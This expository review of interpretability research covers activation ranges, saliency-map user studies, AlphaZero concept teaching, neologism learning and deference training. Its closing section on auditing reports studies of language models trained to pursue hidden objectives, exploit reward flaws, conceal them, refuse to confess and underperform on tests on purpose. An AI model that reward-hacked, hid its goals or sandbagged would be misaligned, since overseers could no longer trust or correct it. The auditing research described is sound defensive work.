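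Moderate activations can also help to expose misleading associations that a network has learned. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) examined moderate activations of a network's output units on an artificial dataset and found associations that the strongest activations did not reveal. For example, if a network had learned to associate cows with grass, the top photographs for "cow" might all show cows on grass, which would look reasonable. A photograph of an empty meadow with a moderate "cow" score would make the association easier to notice.

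More recent work treats the strength of an activation as informative. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts produce separate, roughly bell-shaped distributions of activation in the same neuron. If nouns usually produced an activation near 2 and dates one near 6, an activation of 6 would suggest a date even though the neuron responds to both. An activation of 4 would be ambiguous. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, by Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, proposes a score for how well such distributions separate and uses it to compare sparse autoencoder features with the original model's neurons.

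### Explaining the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng's own method describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept appears in the picture, estimated from labels or by a network trained on images and text. A unit described as "3 × snow + 1 × dog" should have an activation of about 3 for a ski slope, 1 for a dog indoors and 4 for a dog in the snow. The method fits the weights to photographs from the entire range of activations and uses at most ten concepts, so the description can include weaker roles as well as the strongest one.

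On new photographs, the predictions for units near the end of ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations. The best of three earlier methods, which concentrated on strong activations, reached 0.19. Oikarinen and Weng then replaced each unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's results, on a scale where always using the unit's average activation scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their method scored 0.07, and the best earlier method 0.02. Fitting the whole range of activations helped, but these longer descriptions still missed most of what the units contributed to the network's answers.

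## Can examples teach people concepts and judgements they do not share?

Most people who see a photograph of a barn expect an image classifier to label it "barn", because that is what they would call it. They are usually right, since a good classifier mostly agrees with people. Explaining a classifier through examples is harder when it disagrees with people or has learned something they don't know, because the examples then have to change what people already believe.

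### Expecting the classifier to agree

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* calls this expectation "belief projection". In the 2021 experiment, people saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one the classifier ResNet-50 had chosen. They never learned whether their predictions were right. The researchers picked photographs so that the network was wrong two thirds of the time. A person who always knew the true label and expected the network to choose it would score 100% when the network was right, 0% when it was wrong, and 33% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

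Some participants also saw four training images, two from each category. To choose them, the researchers used a stand-in for the human learner, a copy of ResNet-50 with a new last layer that could learn from just four images. They applied Yang and Shafto's formula for Bayesian teaching to a single decision instead of a whole model, favouring sets of images that led the stand-in to ResNet-50's answer. Suppose ResNet-50 labelled a barn "flagpole". If one set makes the stand-in 90% likely to say "flagpole" and another makes it 30% likely, the formula favours the first set by three to one.

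The researchers applied the same idea to pixels, scoring each one by how likely the network was to reach the same answer when that pixel was visible. The scores form a saliency map, and the calculation is identical to that of an existing attribution method.

In all, 631 people made about 150 predictions each in 15 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether people saw helpful examples, randomly chosen examples or none, whether they saw saliency maps, and whether the categories had their real names or were just "A" and "B". The main comparison was between 76 people who saw no explanation and 66 who saw helpful examples, saliency maps and real names:

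| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People without explanations did project their beliefs, and the explanations reduced this. But even with explanations, people predicted the network's mistakes less accurately than random guessing would. If people behaved the same way with a more reliable network, the explanations would improve their overall score only if that network made mistakes more than about 36% of the time, because below that rate the loss in the first row would outweigh the gain in the second.

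### What the examples and the maps contributed

Most of the improvement on mistakes came from the saliency maps. In the barn photograph, for instance, the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building, which hints that the network may have labelled the image "flagpole".

However, the maps also made people doubt the network when it was right. In the study's regressions, the maps lowered the odds of predicting the true label by about 35% when the network was wrong and 43% when it was right. They seem to have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at spotting mistakes. The full explanation did slightly better. People predicted the true label more often when the network was right than when it was wrong, and the full explanation widened this gap from 18 to 23 percentage points.

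The examples had less effect. Seeing examples of any kind made no significant difference compared with seeing none. When ResNet-50 was right, helpful examples roughly doubled people's odds of a correct prediction compared with random ones, but they had no significant effect when it was wrong. Similarly, the learner network's estimate of how helpful a set of examples would be predicted people's success only when ResNet-50 was right.

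Examples helped most with unfamiliar categories. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from four pictures, and will then agree with the network more often. But they have learned about terriers, and they agree with the network because its judgement is correct in this case. When the network called a barn a flagpole, four pictures led another network to the same answer but did not persuade people. Experiments by Milli and colleagues also suggested that a network may learn things from examples that people don't notice.

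### How people read a saliency map

A year later, Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed an account of why a map changes someone's mind. People imagine the map they would give to justify each possible answer, then compare the real map with those:

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, e′))]

Here c is a possible answer, x is the photograph, e is the map on the screen, and e′ is the map the person would draw for that answer. P(c | x) is how strongly the person expected that answer before seeing the map, which mostly reflects their own opinion. The similarity is 1 when the two maps highlight the same places in the same proportions, and λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against an answer.

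Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and a person thinks the network is 80% likely to label it "toaster" and 20% likely to label it "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.9 to the one they would draw for "quill" and 0.3 to the one they would draw for "toaster". If λ is 4, the probability they give to "quill" rises from 20% to 73%.

If the theory is right, a map can only help viewers choose among reasons they could have thought of themselves. A map that looks equally unlike both of the person's own maps would not change their belief. It would therefore be hard to use maps to teach people a concept they lack, because they would have no map of their own to match it with.

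### Radiologists and a network's diagnoses

Experts may be better at learning how a network judges images in their own field. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tested this with seven radiology residents and a medical student. The network diagnosed pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from chest X-rays. For each new X-ray, participants first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw four earlier cases (a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative), along with saliency maps, and predicted the network's diagnosis of the new X-ray.

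Participants correctly predicted the network's answer on 6 of 8 X-rays on average. The network was wrong on half of the X-rays, so someone who diagnosed all 8 correctly and expected the network to agree would have scored 4. The participants' predictions also tracked the network's answers after the researchers controlled for the participants' own diagnoses.

This is a better result than the one with barns and flagpoles, but the maps revealed much of the answer. Each map showed the network's estimate, pixel by pixel, of the probability of a collapsed lung, and the network based its diagnosis on those estimates. A participant who saw a large bright patch could predict "pneumothorax" without having learned anything about how the network classifies X-rays. The study also had no group that made predictions without seeing explanations.

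In a second part of the study, participants decided whether to certify the network for similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases when it was right and 25 of 64 when it was wrong. Adding examples to the maps made no reliable difference, and the decisions mostly followed whether the participant agreed with the diagnosis.

### Looking for chess ideas that people lack

Both studies tried to teach people a network's answers to questions that people can answer themselves. Chess is a harder test because the best programs have played better than any human for decades and may use ideas that no human player has. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games.

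Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero's activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such concepts become less prominent deeper in a network. It studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts people don't have, or may have discarded information that was no longer needed.

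Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched directly for unfamiliar concepts and then tried to teach them to people. They had to find each concept's direction without labelled examples, because people cannot label examples of a concept they do not have. They used AlphaZero's search instead. Before choosing a move, the program plays out many possible continuations and compares them, so each position has a continuation it chooses and others it rejects. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present in the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones.

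The researchers turned this into a convex optimisation problem, a kind of problem in which a computer can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

Here v is the direction that represents the concept, zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v, so making it small leaves most of them at zero. In a layer with two units, suppose the activations are (3, 1) in the preferred continuation and (1, 2) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 and 1, so it satisfies the condition, while (0, 1) gives 1 and 2 and fails. An all-zero direction would also satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to require the preferred continuation to score higher by some positive margin.

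The inequality is reversed for plans that aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece. Each direction also had to satisfy the condition for several rejected continuations that branched off from the preferred one at different moves, which makes an accidental solution less likely. The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Any concept that explained the disagreement was probably one AlphaZero had learned late.

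### Filtering the candidates

Most directions found this way were no use for teaching. Some fitted only one position, and others represented ideas that players already know.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the same inequalities hold. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

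As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than when it trained on prototypes. But training on prototypes also made the student better at random positions, so the prototypes seem to have taught it some general chess as well as the particular concept.

The second filter measured novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on grandmasters' games and on its own games, and found the main directions in each set. They then tried to rebuild the concept's direction from each:

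novelty = error using grandmasters' games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive however many of the main directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would survive both filters. A positive score means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. It can't show that no player has ever had the idea, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the concepts combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways.

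### Testing four grandmasters

All four participants had held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. First they tried to find the best move in each position. Next they saw the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero preferred. Finally they tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

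| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after.

One concept shows what the grandmasters had to learn. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, and four moves after the first bishop move White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost. Another puzzle for the same concept had a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, calling the pawn advance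 "not natural", but later improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept.

It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and prevent threats, but warn that this description may be incomplete.

### The concept or the positions

The grandmasters can't have succeeded by memorising positions, because the final puzzles were new to them and each puzzle's stage was chosen at random. It is less certain that they learned the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might conclude that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves and long-term sacrifices, and start looking for those. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level already look for surprising moves routinely.

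A control group could have tested this, but the grandmasters had no equivalent of the student network's control with random positions. Another test would be to teach a player one concept, then give them puzzles for that concept and for an untaught one. If the scores rose equally for both, the player probably learned AlphaZero's general style. The student network's improvement on random positions shows that such general learning is possible.

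With so few puzzles, chance matters too. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but not by a simple count of rises and falls (p = 0.11). The researchers reasonably call the result a proof of concept.

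The experiment was also a weak test of how well examples can teach. The positions were typical of each concept, and a network had learned from them, but nobody chose them to address what a particular grandmaster was likely to misunderstand. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, so they can find out why their first idea fails.

### Teaching by conversation

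A language model could also adapt its teaching to the person. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes agentic interpretability, in which a model helps people understand it through conversation. The model would keep track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question.

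They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but has trouble with slower positional play, then introduce an unfamiliar concept under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37". It would answer the player's questions and set puzzles to find gaps in their understanding. This resembles the reasoning between teacher and student in Shafto and colleagues' equations, except that the teacher can ask what the student thinks instead of assuming it.

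The paper proposes a test but contains no experiment. The researchers choose a property c = f(x, y) of a model's input x and output y, such as whether the model would rate y as a good answer. After the conversation, the person predicts c for new cases, and the researchers check the predictions against the model. If they cannot compute f, they can use a less direct measure, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

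This test would be hard to run because the person's replies are part of the method. Two people will have different conversations with the same model, so it is hard to repeat an experiment or to know what caused its result. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development. That would be cheaper, but a stand-in may learn from explanations that mean nothing to a person, as the learner network did with barns and flagpoles.

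### New words for machine concepts

A made-up name like "super_chess_37" could itself be useful. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar words encourage people to assume that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. Researchers once named a unit the "sentiment neuron" because it roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would remind them that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet found.

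Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also argue that a word is easier to use than a description. People could describe a house each time they mentioned one, but without the word they would find it much harder to arrive at "houseboat" or "courthouse". One objection is that a long description in ordinary language can do the same job, and they accept that such a description may exist for any concept. They also accept that having a word for something is different from understanding it. A person who hears "super_chess_37" for the first time still needs examples or a description.

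Later in 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried teaching new words to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added each word to the model's vocabulary, put it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and paired each request with an answer that showed the intended concept. Training changed only the list of numbers that represents the new word. The seven concepts included one-sentence answers, flattery and wrong answers, and each word had 2,100 training examples.

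The researchers measured how much of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training answers each word reproduced:

score = (with the word − usual) / (training − usual)

The model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers for one concept averaged 1.2. A new word that brought the model's average down to 22 would close about half of that gap, and so score about 50%. The new words scored 92% on average, though the one for long answers scored only 36%.

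The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. Its descriptions were often useful, although it had never seen a definition. To test them, the researchers replaced the new word in a request with its description and measured the effect on the answers. Descriptions scored 83% on average, compared with 39% for the best one-word synonyms. Results varied between concepts, and for a word that made the model say "like" very often, the description scored only 32%, while the new word scored 103%.

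The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median answer of a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, and Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

This is good evidence that a model can make a true statement about a concept it learned only from examples, but much weaker evidence that people can learn machine concepts this way. The test measures whether a description changes a model's behaviour, and "lack" passes even though a person would learn almost nothing from it. Most of the concepts, such as brevity and flattery, were also already familiar to people. A more demanding experiment used answers to which a stronger model assigned higher probability,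 which is closer to a concept people lack. A new word could convey this concept to Gemma, but the experiment did not test whether people could learn it.

### Persuasive but inaccurate explanations

A model's explanation of itself may be convincing but wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that models have little insight into why they succeed or fail, just as fluent speakers often can't state the grammar rules they follow. They add that conversation may be the wrong way to study a model that is trying to deceive, and that inspecting a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better.

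A model's description can be misleading without any intention to deceive. Gemma's description of its word for wrong answers included truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. The training answers were instead deliberately incorrect, but someone who read only the description would have no reason to doubt it.

Adapting an explanation to the learner, as a good teacher does, could strengthen the belief projection that teaching is supposed to correct. Yang and colleagues propose that people judge an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. If so, a model can convince people by predicting the explanation they expect and giving it. Someone who assumes that a network recognises dogs by their snouts would readily accept an explanation about snouts, even if the network relies on grass.

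Kim and colleagues suggest a safeguard that they compare to surgery on a patient who is awake. Researchers would change a model's activations during the conversation and ask it to explain what happened. If its explanation conflicted with the known change, they would know that the model was mistaken or lying. Their prediction test is another check, provided that the new cases come from outside the conversation. If the model chose the cases, it could choose ones that fit its explanation, and a person could predict all of those correctly while still being wrong about the rest.

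## Which explanations help people judge decisions and find faults?

People who use an image classifier at work need to know whether its answer about a given picture is right, and seldom need to know what its hidden units respond to. People who check a model before its release need to know what it has wrongly learned. An explanation could still help with either job even if it teaches people little about a hidden unit.

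### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Each participant saw the photograph and the network's label and confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map, and another group saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours among the training images with that label. In one case the network labelled a bee eater "lorikeet". The neighbours were real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked.

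Two of the three heat maps came from the classifier, one through GradCAM and the other through extremal perturbation, which looks for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest confidence. The third came from a separate program that marks the main object in any picture and does not use the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday ImageNet classes | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
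| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The network had labelled about a third of these images correctly. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were adversarial images. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%. Every group beat that score on ImageNet, but none reached it on the dog images.

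Participants did significantly better on ImageNet with nearest neighbours than with GradCAM. All participants had also seen three typical photographs of the predicted class before each question, so the advantage seems to come from showing the nearest photographs in particular.

The results change when the mix of images matches normal use, where most labels are right. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the scores for ordinary photographs to reflect this. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted any label with at least 55% confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who saw heat maps scored about 6 to 8 points above the rule. But the main-object map did about as well as the other two, so the benefit can't depend much on what a heat map reveals about the classifier.

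On dog photographs, only people shown neighbours beat the automatic rule, by 82.9% to 81.1%. The same kind of explanation scored 57.2% in the table. Explanations generally made people accept more labels, which helps when the network is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. The neighbours of an adversarial dog photograph also tended to show a nearly identical breed, and a lay person can't easily tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter.

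A small test with machine learning researchers also favoured neighbours. Six who used them averaged 77%, and five who used GradCAM averaged 68%.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations make people believe a network even when it is wrong. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, mostly on photographs of birds. They hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

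The studies covered GradCAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of an image, so it can show a map of the evidence it used. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both compare parts of a photograph with prototypes from the training images, but ProtoTree works through a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether a prototype is present.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the right one, so guessing would score 25%.

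| Birds | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a right prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right species when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right species when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. GradCAM's 71.2%, which looks like an exception to the generally poor results, probably measures how well people could tell which species the network had chosen. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to identify that choice. When the network was wrong, people with GradCAM identified its choice 53.6% of the time and the right species only 26.4% of the time. The heat maps showed people which species the network had chosen, so they helped people find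 the right one only when the network was right.

With the prototype methods, people also did not see the similarities the classifiers relied on. For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the classifier's.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for grouping prototypes by class and hiding their activation values, since many such classifiers don't work that way. The criticism is fair with regard to the prototype scores, but a full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes for one prediction, each with a heat map, a similarity score and a weight. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations after participants in pilot studies found the full ProtoTree overwhelming.

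Participants liked having explanations anyway. On average, they said a classifier without them would have to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Teaching people when to rely on a model

An alternative is to teach people beforehand where a model is reliable, so that they don't have to judge an explanation each time. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, chose the teaching examples with a simple model of the learner. The learner starts with a habit, such as never using the AI. Each example replaces the habit with a rule for all sufficiently similar cases. The program looks for a set of examples D that makes the total error small:

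L(D) = Σ error(final answer to question i after learning from D)

The final answer is the AI's if the learner relies on it, and the learner's own otherwise. At each step, the program adds the example and the range of cases it should cover that together lower L the most.

Suppose a person gets 60% of questions right on both soccer and music, and the AI gets all the soccer questions right and all the music questions wrong. If the person never uses the AI, a soccer example could raise their soccer score from 60% to 100%, but a music example would change nothing, because they already answer those questions themselves. For someone who always uses the AI, only the music example would help.

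Mozannar and colleagues tried this on 150 people who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group worked through nine chosen examples and wrote down a lesson from each. A second group learned from examples picked with LIME, an attribution method. A third group had no teaching but, unlike the others, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

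Scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the right one, averaged 58.2 with the chosen examples, 52.9 with LIME and 57.6 without teaching. Teaching therefore roughly made up for not seeing the AI's answer. It helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, but they also relied on the AI more often when it was wrong.

Half of the people taught with the chosen examples wrote the right lessons, such as that the AI was good at a certain topic. They scored 62.8, and the other half scored 53.5. Some of this gap may be because the people who wrote the right lessons were paying more attention. With LIME, only 14 of 50 people wrote the right lessons, which is better evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

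*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) adds written rules to the examples. A program finds groups of cases where either the person or the AI does better, and a language model describes each group. The program then looks for counterexamples, such as a busy city street that fits the description "highway during the night", and the language model revises the description to exclude them. Learners answer a question from the group, find out whether they and the AI were right, and see the description and a gallery of similar cases.

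This teaching improved people's accuracy when they worked with an image model, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They first checked whether the language model's mistakes followed patterns worth teaching, using two measures:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

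error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group of questions counted if the model got at least a third of them wrong (an error ratio of 0.5 or more). For GPT-3.5-turbo, the model in the earlier study, two health subjects met this standard and accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions. So there were patterns worth teaching, but the 2023 method was poor at finding them automatically.

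Measuring success by the accuracy of people's final answers was also part of the problem, because someone may know that a model is bad at algebra and still be unable to solve the equation. In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people the patterns helped them anticipate when the model would fail but did not make their final answers more accurate.

These models were weak compared with current ones, and better models may have fewer simple patterns that people can be taught. On a set of school maths problems, five types of problem met the standard for GPT-3.5-turbo, but only one did for the stronger GPT-4o.

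Medical studies give mixed results too. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that novices who had trained with an AI's help were better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice when diagnosing cancer, but the benefit for wrong advice depended on the confidence threshold at which the AI's output counted as a cancer diagnosis. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) found that giving lay people examples and information in advance did not ensure that they trusted a skin cancer detection AI appropriately.

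### Predicting a biased classifier

Heat maps can be much better at helping people find a general fault in a classifier than at helping them judge a single answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but mostly relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting, so the maps couldn't give the answers away.

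The experiment had two more versions. In one, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. In the other, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. As a control, some participants saw maps made without the classifier, which highlighted whatever stands out in a picture. The table gives the scores from the final test, where guessing would score 50%.

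| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map made without the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| GradCAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

Heat maps helped a lot with the biased classifier. A person who sees the snow highlighted behind several wolves can work out the rule and apply it to a new photograph. GradCAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion all gave significant improvements across the three tests. On leaves, the gains were smaller and different methods worked best. On foxes, no method helped significantly.

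Colin and colleagues looked for a property of the maps to explain this. Deletion scores, the usual measure of faithfulness, did not predict which maps helped people. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. Knowing where to look is enough to tell snow from grass, but not to tell apart the ears of two kinds of fox. The study had only three pairs of classes, so something else about the foxes could be responsible, but the explanation fits the failure of heat maps on dog breeds.

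### Faults that the data doesn't contain

The snow was visible in the photographs that people studied. A heat map needs a picture in which the fault occurs, and so does a gallery of real examples. Suppose a classifier goes wrong whenever a certain sticker is in view, and one photograph in 100,000 contains the sticker. The probability that a random collection of 50,000 photographs contains no such picture is

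(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 61%

If the collection contains no example of the fault, no way of ranking or highlighting its contents can reveal the fault. This is certain to be the case if someone planted the fault deliberately and removed the evidence. But the network's weights still connect the sticker with the wrong answer, so a program that synthesises inputs from those weights can in principle draw the sticker even if nobody has photographed it.

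Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50. Some were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label any picture "bullfrog". Others were triggered by a style, such as redrawing a picture with the texture of jelly beans. The rest were triggered by ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label a photograph "cicada" about 31% of the time. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 points, so an ordinary test would probably not have revealed the faults.

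The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained the patches, an advantage that a real investigator might not have. They measured how well each heat map matched the position of the patch. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

They then tried nine ways of synthesising the trigger without any such pictures. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

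No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked on the styles. The Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* was among the worst. Another version, in which a small network draws the image, was among the best when the researchers aimed it at the output class. It worked less well when they aimed it at hidden units that raised the output. A trigger may depend on many units at once, and a hidden unit may respond to things unrelated to the fault.

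Most of the other successful methods came from research on adversarial attacks. One adjusts the code of an image generator until the picture it draws, pasted onto a photograph, changes the network's label. Another, SNAFUE, uses such pictures to search a collection of natural image patches, then pastes the closest matches onto photographs and keeps those that fool the network most. These patches show real objects, such as a fork or an apple, which people can name more easily than synthetic patterns. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, though not by a significant margin.

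This experiment shows that synthesis can find faults without examples of them, but it doesn't fairly compare synthesis with attribution, because the attribution test measured the overlap between a map and a patch, while the synthesis test measured people's answers. A heat map that only roughly covers an emoji might still let a person notice it. Casper and colleagues also didn't test top photographs from the altered training data. The patches were in about one in 3,000 training images, or more than 400 in all, so someone with that data might have found them quickly by looking at the pictures labelled "bullfrog".

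A list of eight options also makes the search much easier than it would be in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so accidental ones may be harder to find.

### Auditing language models

An audit of a language model looks for hidden or unintended behaviour, and the auditor can question the model as well as inspect it. In a 2025 exercise, four teams searched for the hidden objective of a model that developers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Three found it. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool helped, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

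Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden goal. In another case, it used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used agents to measure what each tool adds. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger form of this training.

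The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most versions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

Chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools also worked from outside the model, but used a second language model to write many varied prompts. The success rate was 58.0% when these prompts had the target continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant, 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of the target's reply.

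Tools that used the model's internals did less well, and their value depended on how the target was trained. For targets trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For targets given the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. If those targets had learned from demonstrations, no tool, whether or not it used internals, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

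Continuing plain text probably works so well on models trained on documents because it leads them to write something like those documents, which gives the investigator a glimpse of training data it can't access. Having a model write the user's message can have a similar effect. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this clue. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped.

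Questioning a model from outside has limits too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise in which such questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Sparse autoencoder features helped little overall but made a difference in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 when the features were added, because features for AI governance and criticism of government suggested topics to ask about. With activation oracles, which describe activations in words, the investigator found it in 14 of 16 runs.

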